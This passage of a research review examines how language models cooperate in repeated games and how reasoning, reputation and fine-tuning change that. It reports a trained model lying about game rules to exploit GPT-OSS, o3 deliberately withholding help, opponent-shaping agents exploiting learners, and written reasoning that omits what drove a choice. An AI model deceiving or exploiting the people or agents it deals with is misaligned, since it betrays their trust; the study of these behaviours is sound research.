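Two of the three reasoning-trained models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated much more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and a reminder about long-run payoffs widened the gap for Qwen3. Two studies from 2025, however, concluded that models that reason cooperate less and leave their groups poorer. The findings conflict partly because much of the 2025 evidence comes from single-round games. The studies also use "reasoning" to mean different things.

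### Reasoning at answer time and reasoning training

A model reasons at answer time when it writes out steps before its answer. An experimenter can switch this on or off with a prompt or a setting, without changing the weights. Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming that produces reasoning models, does change the weights, so it may affect a model's choices even when the model answers immediately. General ability also rises from one model generation to the next, because developers use larger networks, more data and better methods. Comparing an older chat model with a newer reasoning model varies answer-time reasoning, reasoning training and general ability at once.

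### Switching reasoning on in the same model

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a project, which doubles all contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back only 50 points from its own 100, but if all four contribute, each ends with 200.

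GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When the prompt required it to list reasoning steps first, contributions were already much lower with five or six steps, and were 33% with fifteen. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered contributions by 57.7%. The model's weights did not change, so this experiment isolates the effect of reasoning at answer time. But the effect may depend on the content of the steps as well as their number. In one five-step answer, the model ended by checking that the choice served its self-interest, which the prompt had not asked it to do. The request to reflect may also have implied that the first answer was wrong.

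Other experiments of this kind found much smaller effects. When Li and Shirado turned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode, contributions fell only from 99% to 93%, and cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 96%. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often with thinking as without it.

OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how much it reasons. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's average contribution in a repeated public goods game rose with the setting, from 9.3 tokens out of 20 to 11.1 and then 12.6. The highest setting was run only once, so the last figure is uncertain.

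The largest effects come from matches in which the model can see a long history of play. Besides the collapse in Llama 3.3 described earlier, Liu and colleagues report that written reasoning lowered cooperation by 77 percentage points in Qwen2.5 Coder and 65 in Gemma 3, but they picked the game with the largest gap for each model. Written reasoning can turn a cooperative model into a defecting one, but how often it does so depends on the model, the prompt and the history of play.

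### Reasoning-trained models and their predecessors

Li and Shirado also compared chat models with reasoning models from the same developer. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in two one-round games, and how often it punished a partner who had given it nothing after the model had given 50 points. A model that punished lost 6 points, and its partner lost 30.

| Chat model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Punishment |
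|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 |

The two models in each pair differ in both training and answer-time reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that they are otherwise largely similar because their developers released them close together, but they could not check this.

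The reasoning models cooperated very little, but they did not simply maximise points. Flash Thinking and R1 punished their partners in most trials, even though punishing reduced their own points and no later round followed in which it could change the partner's behaviour. They seem to have kept a willingness to retaliate after losing nearly all willingness to give first.

In a further experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o contributed almost all the time and earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740. These figures make sense only as a group's total gain compared with keeping all its points. The maximum possible gain is 4,000.

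In mixed groups, o1 contributed more as the match went on and GPT-4o contributed less, so both moved towards what the others were doing. In groups with two players of each model, contributions fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Each o1 player earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall. The opening prompt described future interaction only as uncertain, which gave o1 little reason to contribute in the first round. Once players in an all-o1 group rarely contributed, a player who responded to the others would rarely contribute either.

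### Contributions with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a game of fifteen rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. In the sanctioning group, a member could then spend one token to give another member one token or take away three. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

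| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Choice of sanctioning group | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
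| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than all the non-reasoning models, but they failed in different ways. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed over the match. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about half its tokens every round, whatever happened. At high effort, it contributed more, but it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. The loss came from punishment, which destroys four tokens each time it is used, whereas a reward only moves one token from one player to another.

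Low and high contributions were both reasonable policies. Suppose all seven players join the group without sanctions and each stops contributing for good after anyone free-rides. A free-rider gets 47.4 tokens once and 20 a round afterwards, while steady contributors get 32 a round. Contributing then earns more on average than free-riding if the chance of another round is at least 56%.

The study is weaker evidence about reciprocity between two players. The researchers changed the players' labels every round, so nobody could reward or punish an individual for what they did in an earlier round. A player could only sanction someone within the current round or respond to the group.

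The comparison helps separate the effect of training from that of answer-time reasoning. The prompt asked every model to justify its decision in words, so the presence of written reasons alone can't explain the difference between the reasoning models and the others. But the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and two of the four others did not.

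Nash equilibria and free-riding appeared more often in the written reasons of models whose cooperation declined than in those of models whose cooperation grew. These reasons may be incomplete. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a model that treated one kind of partner differently, although its reasoning did not clearly mention the relevant fact about that partner.

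Comparing successive checkpoints of Nemotron-Cascade comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training. The model's cooperation hardly changed during the mathematics and programming stages, whereas the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 would suggest a collapse. This evidence comes from one small model, which had already been through other training before both stages.

### Why defecting once is compatible with reciprocity

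In a single round with a stranger, a reciprocator has no past move to respond to and no later round to influence. A player can therefore defect in single rounds and still cooperate in a repeated game, as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in experiments by Pal and colleagues. But a model that cooperates in single rounds may be an unconditional cooperator, which any partner can exploit.

Whether a defection counts against a reciprocal player depends on when it happens:

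| Defection | Does it count as a failure? |
|---|---|
| In a single round with a stranger | No, although it lowers the joint payoff |
| Right after the partner defects | No, this is ordinary retaliation |
| In a last round that both players know about, as with GPT-5 | Not for a player who wants points, but it gives the partner a reason to defect earlier |
| In the first round of a long match with a partner who would reciprocate | Yes, because it can start a cycle of retaliation |
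| In the middle of steady mutual cooperation | Yes |
| Long after the partner has returned to cooperation | Yes, because the player does not recover |

Continuing to cooperate with a partner who always defects is also a failure. One-round experiments can't detect any of these failures.

### Repetition and changing partners

In *CoopEval*, Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues compared single rounds with several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3 30B. The models played against one another and against copies of themselves, each prompted to maximise its own points.

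The four dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game in which both players move at once. In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which is high enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. The prompt showed the last three rounds. In the two reputation versions, players met new partners every round. In one, they saw only the partner's recent record, and in the other, they saw a longer record that also covered the partner's earlier partners.

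The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 9.7% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 77.0% | 33.2% | 35.9% | 88.5% | 58.7% |
| New partners, short record | 40.7% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
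| New partners, longer record | 35.8% | 10.2% | 2.3% | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| Mediator | 83.3% | 47.4% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 69.5% |
| Contract | 84.3% | 87.6% | 71.0% | 77.8% | 80.1% |

In single rounds, the five recent models almost always defected, including Qwen3 and the version of Gemini that did not reason. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that developers now train all models on reasoning written by earlier ones. If so, reasoning training could affect even a model that never reasons before answering.

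The prompt probably matters too. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs multiplied by 100, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time. Their prompt did not ask it to maximise points or to think step by step, and GPT-4o had to name one move instead of giving a probability for each. Some of the selfishness in single rounds may therefore be obedience to the instruction to maximise points.

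In a direct test of answer-time reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with and without it. On the same scale, its own average payoff in repeated games was 63% with reasoning and 65% without, a difference well within the margin of error. In single rounds, it was 9% with reasoning and 13% without. Payoffs are not an exact measure of how often each version cooperated.

Repetition raised the average from 7% to 59%, so models that defected in single rounds could still sustain a good deal of cooperation. Repetition helped least in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where the opening defections by GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 mentioned earlier occurred.

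When partners changed every round, the gain from cooperation fell by 45% with the short record and by 61% with the longer one. The researchers prove that cooperation can still be an equilibrium with changing partners if future rounds are likely enough, the records are long enough, and the players interpret them correctly. A player that defects against a known exploiter gets a defection on its own record, and a later partner who sees only that record can't tell punishment from exploitation. The longer record includes the information needed to tell them apart, yet the models cooperated less when they had it.

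The models also responded unevenly to reputation. They defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with short records, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, whereas a player who understood the incentives would cooperate more.

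The researchers then simulated a population in which higher-scoring models become more common. The average rose to 99% in the repeated games and fell to 2% in single rounds. Selection therefore favoured models that cooperate well over many rounds, but the simulation only changed the shares of six fixed models and added no new exploiters.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. In a typical design, it cooperates if everyone delegates. If anyone holds out, it defects on behalf of those who delegated. This makes delegating safe, and players gain nothing by holding out. Contracts change the payoffs instead. If a player who defects in this prisoner's dilemma must give the other player 2 points, defecting on a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3. Cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does, so it is the best move even in a single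 round.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

A contract does not require players to remember or answer a partner's move, so high cooperation under one is not reciprocity. It does show that the models could recognise when cooperation served their own interests. *CoopEval* used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' written reasons and found that, for most decisions, those reasons included the model's own payoff.

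### Ability and willingness

Poor cooperation can also come from misunderstanding the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tries to separate inability from unwillingness in tasks where agents lose nothing by helping others. GPT-4.1 mini did badly because it made mistakes, and its private reasoning rarely mentioned withholding help. OpenAI's o3 withheld help on purpose and often wrote about "leverage" and bargaining positions, although the task contained no market. Self-interest can't fully explain o3's behaviour, since it had nothing to lose by helping.

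This is evidence that greater ability does not guarantee cooperation. It does not isolate the effect of ability, because the models also differ in their training, and none of the other studies isolates it either. Isolating it would require comparing models that differ in size or amount of training data but had the same later training.

### The newest reasoning models

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Celso de Melo, Zishan Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play twenty rounds against programs that were generous or extortionate. The prompts also gave the partner a good, bad or unknown reputation and showed a face that reacted to each round. The three models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. Three older models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0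 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated 74% of the time with generous partners.

The newer models' restraint denied extortionate partners most of their advantage, although steady cooperation with a fixed extortioner scores better in the long run.

The researchers tested whether the models understood the payoffs with a control game in which cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. The newer models always cooperated, but the older ones did so only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match the partner. The newer models still outperformed the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from training and not from reasoning at the moment of choice. However, the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training, and only the newer models had to explain every move in the main matches.

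The newer models differed most in the last round against generous partners. Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini cooperated in 26 of 30 matches against partners with a good reputation and in 20 of 30 against partners with an unknown one. Claude gave up 2 points by cooperating, since defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points and mutual cooperation earned 5. A partner that knows it is playing Claude could safely defect in the final round, and one that knows it is playing GPT-5.2 has a reason to stop cooperating before GPT-5.2 does.

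## Fine-tuning on game payoffs

The simplest way to train a model on game payoffs is to have copies of it play each other and make the moves that led to high scores more probable. Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025, revised 2026) that this method eliminated cooperation in every game and model family they tried. When they changed how the algorithm scores each move, most training runs produced a model that behaved much like tit-for-tat.

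### How plain self-play training works

Piche and colleagues used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The same model plays both sides of each match. Training leaves its original weights alone and adjusts a small set of added ones, about 0.1% of the total. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model plays a batch of ten-round matches. It samples its moves from its own probabilities, so both cooperation and defection occur unless one has become very rare.
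2. For each move, the program adds up the points that the player earned from that round to the end of the match. It multiplies the next round's points by a discount factor γ, those of the round after by γ², and so on. The total is the move's return.
3. The program subtracts the average return for the same round in a group of other matches. The difference is the move's advantage. If a defection in round four has a return of 14 points and the other matches average 12 from round four onwards, its advantage is +2.
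4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves with positive advantages more probable and moves with negative advantages less probable.

All matches in a group share the same random events, such as the values of the items to be divided, so this kind of luck does not distort the comparison.

### Why defection gets the higher advantage

The return includes later rounds, so an agent loses points when its defection provokes retaliation. The size of the loss depends on how the partner behaves at that stage of training.

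Suppose the player cooperates at random half the time, and the partner responds only to the player's last move. With the standard payoffs, defecting earns the player 2 extra points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, or 1.5 on average when the partner cooperates half the time. The partner's cooperation in the next round adds 3.5 points on average, because it raises the player's payoff from 0 to 3 if the player cooperates and from 1 to 5 if the player defects. With γ = 0.9, a defection therefore reduces the player's expected discounted payoff from the next round by 3.15 points multiplied by the drop it causes in the partner's chance of cooperating.

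| Partner cooperates after C / after D | Gain from defecting now | Loss in the next round | Net effect on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.50 | 0 | +1.50 |
| 60% / 40% | 1.50 | 0.63 | +0.87 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.50 | 2.52 | −1.02 |

Defection has the higher return unless it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating by at least about 48 percentage points. Plain training therefore pushes a weak reciprocator towards defection. The partner is a copy of the same model, so it also defects more, which leaves the player less cooperation to lose by defecting. Once both copies nearly always defect, a player who cooperates loses a point and gets nothing in return.

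Cooperating with a cooperative partner can also reinforce the partner's cooperation. In plain training, the player's return does not include this benefit, because the partner's behaviour changes only in later matches, after its weights have changed.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found this problem in much simpler learners. Two independent learners with random starting strategies usually learned to defect, because each treated the other as a fixed part of its environment. The researchers then had each learner predict the other's next learning step and choose its own update to influence that step. Two such learners came to play tit-for-tat. However, the computation required grows with the square of the number of weights, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models.

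### The collapse in three games

Piche and colleagues used three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They labelled the moves A and B and removed the game's name.

In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each player values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 points apiece, and both players know all the values. They submit claims at the same time, and if their claims on a kind of item total more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. A cooperative player leaves each kind of item to whoever values it more and claims half if they value it equally, while a greedy player claims everything.

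The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds communication. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message before submitting a claim, and both hands become public at the end of the round. The best joint result requires players to be honest about their hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more.

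These are the average payoffs per round for fully cooperative and fully greedy players, calculated from the rules:

| Game | Greedy player against cooperator (T) | Both cooperate (R) | Both greedy (P) | Cooperator against greedy player (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

In the two splitting games, a player gains little from being greedy, while the partner loses much more. In Split No-Comm, the greedy player gains about 14 points and the partner loses 59. In Trust-and-Split, the player gains 2.5 and the partner loses 25. Even fairly unreliable retaliation would make greed unprofitable, so cooperation should be easier to sustain in these games than in the prisoner's dilemma.

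Plain training still ended in greedy play in all three games. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. The models learned to claim every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

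Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on matches of random length, so reasoning backwards from a known last round probably did not cause the collapse. Training on the prisoner's dilemma took only about six hours on a single graphics processor.

One remedy is to reward each player for the sum of both players' points. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way earned 49.9 points each when they played one another, almost the maximum. But against the greedy models from plain training, they earned only 17.5 points, while the greedy models earned 50.6. The summed reward teaches a player to increase its partner's points even when the partner exploits it.

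### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a different remedy that still counts only the player's own points as its goal. It replaces the advantage of each move with a credit that also depends on the partner. In the form that Piche and colleagues used for language models, leaving out some standard terms that keep training stable, the update is:

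change in θ ∝ average over matches of Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

cₜ = Aₜ + βγ Bₜ (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights being trained |
| π(aₜ \| sₜ) | The probability that the model makes move aₜ after history sₜ |
| ∇ log π | The direction in which to change the weights to make that move more probable |
| cₜ | The credit for the player's move in round t |
| Aₜ | The player's own advantage in round t |
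| Bₜ | The partner's advantage in round t |
| Aₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₂, … | The player's own advantages in earlier rounds |
| γ | The discount factor, 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma |
| β | The strength of the added term, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma |

When β is zero, the credit is just the player's own advantage, as in plain training. Otherwise, the sign of the added term depends on whether past rounds went well for the player and whether the current round goes well for the partner.

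Suppose there has been one earlier round, in which the player's advantage was either +2 or −2. In the current round, cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for the partner, and defecting has the opposite effect on both. The added term for cooperating after a good round is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62. The other cases differ only in sign:

| Previous round | Move now | Own advantage | Added term | Credit |
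|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the player (+2) | C | −1 | +1.62 | +0.62 |
| Good for the player (+2) | D | +1 | −1.62 | −0.62 |
| Player exploited (−2) | C | −1 | −1.62 | −2.62 |
| Player exploited (−2) | D | +1 | +1.62 | +2.62 |

Plain training would make defection more likely in both situations. With the added term, the player learns to cooperate after a good round and to defect after being exploited.

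Duque and colleagues derive the term from two assumptions about the partner: it learns to increase its own expected return, and it chooses a move more often the more it expects to earn from it. If so, the player can encourage moves that benefit it by making them more rewarding for the partner, which it does by helping the partner after rounds that went well for the player and hurting the partner after rounds that went badly. The reciprocity therefore comes from both the payoffs and a theory of how partners learn that is built into the training rule.

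Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium. One such equilibrium is for both players to always defect, so the term does not push them towards cooperation once they reach it. Training therefore has to establish cooperation before defection becomes almost universal.

The strength of the added term, β, has to suit the size of the payoffs. The term multiplies two advantages, so doubling all the payoffs doubles the ordinary part of the credit but quadruples the added part. Piche and colleagues rescaled the payoffs and chose a different β for each game. The models turned greedy when β was too small, and when it was too large they learned to bring about losses for themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

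### What the trained players do

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment eight times on each game, using a different random seed each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained players generally cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against an unconditional defector, they lost the first round and then defected. In one sample match, the trained player retaliated after a defection and resumed cooperating when its partner did. This behaviour is close to tit-for-tat, so two such players would also be prone to repeated retaliation after an accidental defection.

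The next table gives average payoffs in the splitting games. In pairs of figures, the trained player's comes first.

| Trained player's partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The cooperators and greedy players in Split No-Comm were fixed programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so Piche and colleagues used models there, training the cooperators on the sum of rewards and the greedy players with plain GRPO.

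Partners earned more by cooperating with the trained player than by being greedy. In Split No-Comm, a greedy partner earned 86.5 points, a cooperator 102.7 and a copy of the trained player 109.8. The order was the same in Trust-and-Split. Against an unconditional cooperator, however, greedy players earned more than cooperators in both games. The trained player lost little to greedy partners, scoring within about 1.3 points of what two greedy players earn from each other.

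The trained player took advantage of cooperators, earning 134.0 points in Split No-Comm while its partner earned 102.7. Part of this gap comes from failed training runs. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages include them. If those two runs scored as greedy players do, the other six averaged about 131 points against the cooperator's 114. The successful runs would then still have exploited a partner who never retaliated, though by a smaller margin than in the overall averages. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation gives about 43 for the trained player and 44 for the cooperator, so the failed runs could explain the whole gap in that game.

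The failed runs also lower the self-play results. Without them, the trained players would have averaged about 119 points with copies of themselves in Split No-Comm, or 93% of the maximum, instead of the 86% that Piche and colleagues report.

### A prompt that asks for tit-for-tat

Training may be unnecessary if a prompt can produce the same behaviour. Piche and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model a prompt that explained tit-for-tat and told it to follow the strategy exactly. For the splitting games, the prompt also defined cooperation and defection. In Trust-and-Split, for example, cooperating meant being honest about one's hand and claiming all the coins or none, depending on who valued them more.

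The prompted model played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, where following the instruction only requires copying a letter. It did not achieve robust cooperation in the other two games, where it first has to work out from the values and claims whether its partner cooperated, and then turn its own decision into numbers. In Trust-and-Split, it also has to compare its partner's message with the hand revealed later.

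Training succeeded with this model in two games where an explicit instruction failed. But the model has only 7 billion parameters, and prompting a model to use a strategy works only if the model can carry it out. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma without such an instruction, but the experiment does not test whether such models could follow the instruction in the splitting games.

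### Which parts of the training matter

Besides adding the new term, Piche and colleagues changed the opponents. In half of the training matches, the model played an earlier version of itself, saved at a previous stage of training. They then removed each part in turn and trained three runs per game. These are the resulting average payoffs in self-play:

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
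|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the added term, the agents turned greedy in every run, and their payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to exactly the payoff for mutual defection. They still played against earlier versions of themselves, so varying the opponents in this way is not enough to preserve cooperation.

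Earlier versions did matter in Split No-Comm, where the payoff without them was almost exactly that of greedy play. All three runs without them failed, compared with a quarter of the full method's runs. Three runs is a small sample, but if leaving out earlier versions had made no difference, all three would fail by chance less than 2% of the time. In Trust-and-Split, leaving them out made no clear difference.

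The group comparison mattered only in Trust-and-Split, where the messages and private hands make returns more erratic. Without the comparison, the model learned almost nothing in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, comparing within a group is the same as comparing with the whole batch, because the game has no random events for a group to share.

### Training a partner to exploit the player

An opponent that learns may find weaknesses that fixed opponents, such as unconditional defectors, miss. Piche and colleagues therefore froze one player's weights and trained a Qwen2.5 7B model with plain GRPO to score as many points as possible against that player in Trust-and-Split.

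When the fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, the much smaller learner did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS, and its lead kept growing. It sometimes misstated the rules to do this. In a round where GPT-OSS held rock and the learner held scissors, the learner might write that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should claim fewer. GPT-OSS went along with such proposals. In a published example, it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering whether the learner might be lying.

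The learner also began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the cost of using that model limited the researchers to one run. The players see both hands and both claims after each round, so either model could have detected the deception and retaliated in the next round.

When the fixed player had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the same kind of learner found no profitable way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This supports the above explanation of the collapse. Plain reinforcement learning teaches a model to respond well to the partner it has, so the model learns to be greedy when that partner retaliates too weakly and to cooperate when the partner retaliates reliably.

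The comparison is less informative about prompted models in general, because GPT-OSS and GPT-5 nano both used low reasoning effort and had no practice at the game, whereas the Advantage Alignment player had trained on it for about two days. Some of the trained player's resistance to exploitation may come from that practice. A greedy player produced by plain training would also be hard to exploit, although a learner would gain nothing by cooperating with it. A learner's failure to find a weakness also doesn't prove that none exists, and Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no worst-case guarantee.

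A player whose weights keep changing is also vulnerable because its partner can influence what it learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied this with the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and an algorithm called ShapeLLM. An ordinary learner updated its weights after every match of twenty rounds. Its partner, the shaper, updated only after five matches in a row, so its reward included the effect of its play on what the learner did next. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and the learner with 0.10, although the learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then kept it at a level that sustained the learner's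 cooperation, and finally withdrew most of the rest. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, but this alone did not produce the effect. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned most from mutual cooperation, both players cooperated in every run. At least in this one small model, then, a player can use its influence over a partner's learning either to exploit the partner or to establish cooperation.

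### Limits of Advantage Alignment

The method is not yet reliable, and its positive results so far cover only Qwen2.5. In one of the two usual kinds of training failure, runs became greedy and the probabilities recorded during play drifted away from those used for training, which led to poor updates and badly formatted answers. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, when the answers became more random and then malformed. These runs used the same prompt and settings as Qwen, so Olmo might still learn with settings tuned for it.

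The algorithm also needs the partner's advantages during training, though the trained agent does not need them to play. They are easy to get in self-play, where the researchers record both players' points, but not when the partner is someone else's agent with unknown goals.

All three games have only two players, which makes reciprocity simpler. As *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) points out, a player with one opponent knows who defected and can direct the punishment at that opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the Advantage Alignment formula for larger groups, which adds a term for each of the other players. Each term multiplies that player's current advantage by the total of the agent's own past advantages. This total is the same in every term and does not show who caused a loss,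 so after one player exploits the agent, the formula favours moves that hurt all the other players as well as the exploiter.

### Training against a mix of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without a special term or any information about the partner's payoffs. They trained small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series as language models do but were not trained on language, to play prisoner's dilemmas of a hundred rounds. Half of the matches were against another learner and half against memory-one strategies drawn at random. The players had to infer which kind of partner they had from its moves and adapt during the match. Training ended in mutual cooperation, but it ended in mutual defection when the researchers identified the partner at the start or left out the random strategies.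 Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by extortion. A player that adapts within a match can be led to accept a smaller share, so other learners discover how to extort it. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforces the change. They expect the approach to suit large language models, which already adapt to what they see in a prompt. However, the choice of partners seems to matter, since playing against earlier versions of itself did not keep Qwen2.5 cooperative without the added term.

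### Selfishness outside the game

Training on a game can also change how a model behaves outside it. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then compared it with the original model on three tasks it had not been trained on: the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say; the social value orientation test, which asks for choices between ways of dividing points between oneself and another person; and a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

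The fine-tuned model may have learned to pick whichever option gives it the highest payoff. That would explain selfish choices in the first two tasks, which involve payoffs, but it less naturally explains answers to a personality questionnaire. A broader change in the model's tendencies would fit *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

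This training rewarded exploitation because the opponent kept cooperating whatever the model did, which gave the model no reason to reciprocate. Against a partner who retaliated reliably, the same reward would have favoured cooperation, so the result does not mean that all training on game payoffs makes models selfish. A model trained against such a partner might become more cooperative in other tasks, or it might only become better at judging when cooperation increases its reward. Piche and colleagues trained a separate player for each game and tested it on that game, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

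## Fine-tuning on moral rewards and moral examples

A model rewarded for its game payoffs can learn reciprocity only from how partners respond in later rounds. Researchers can instead reward a model for following a moral rule, or train it on worked answers that follow one. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) took the first approach in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They argue that preference training leaves a model's values implicit in many comparisons between answers, whereas a reward written as a formula makes them explicit.

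### The training game and its four rewards

The model was the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and the game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt contained a payoff table, both players' actions in the last round, and a question about which action would achieve the highest score, but it did not name the game. Cooperation was labelled "action1" and defection "action2".

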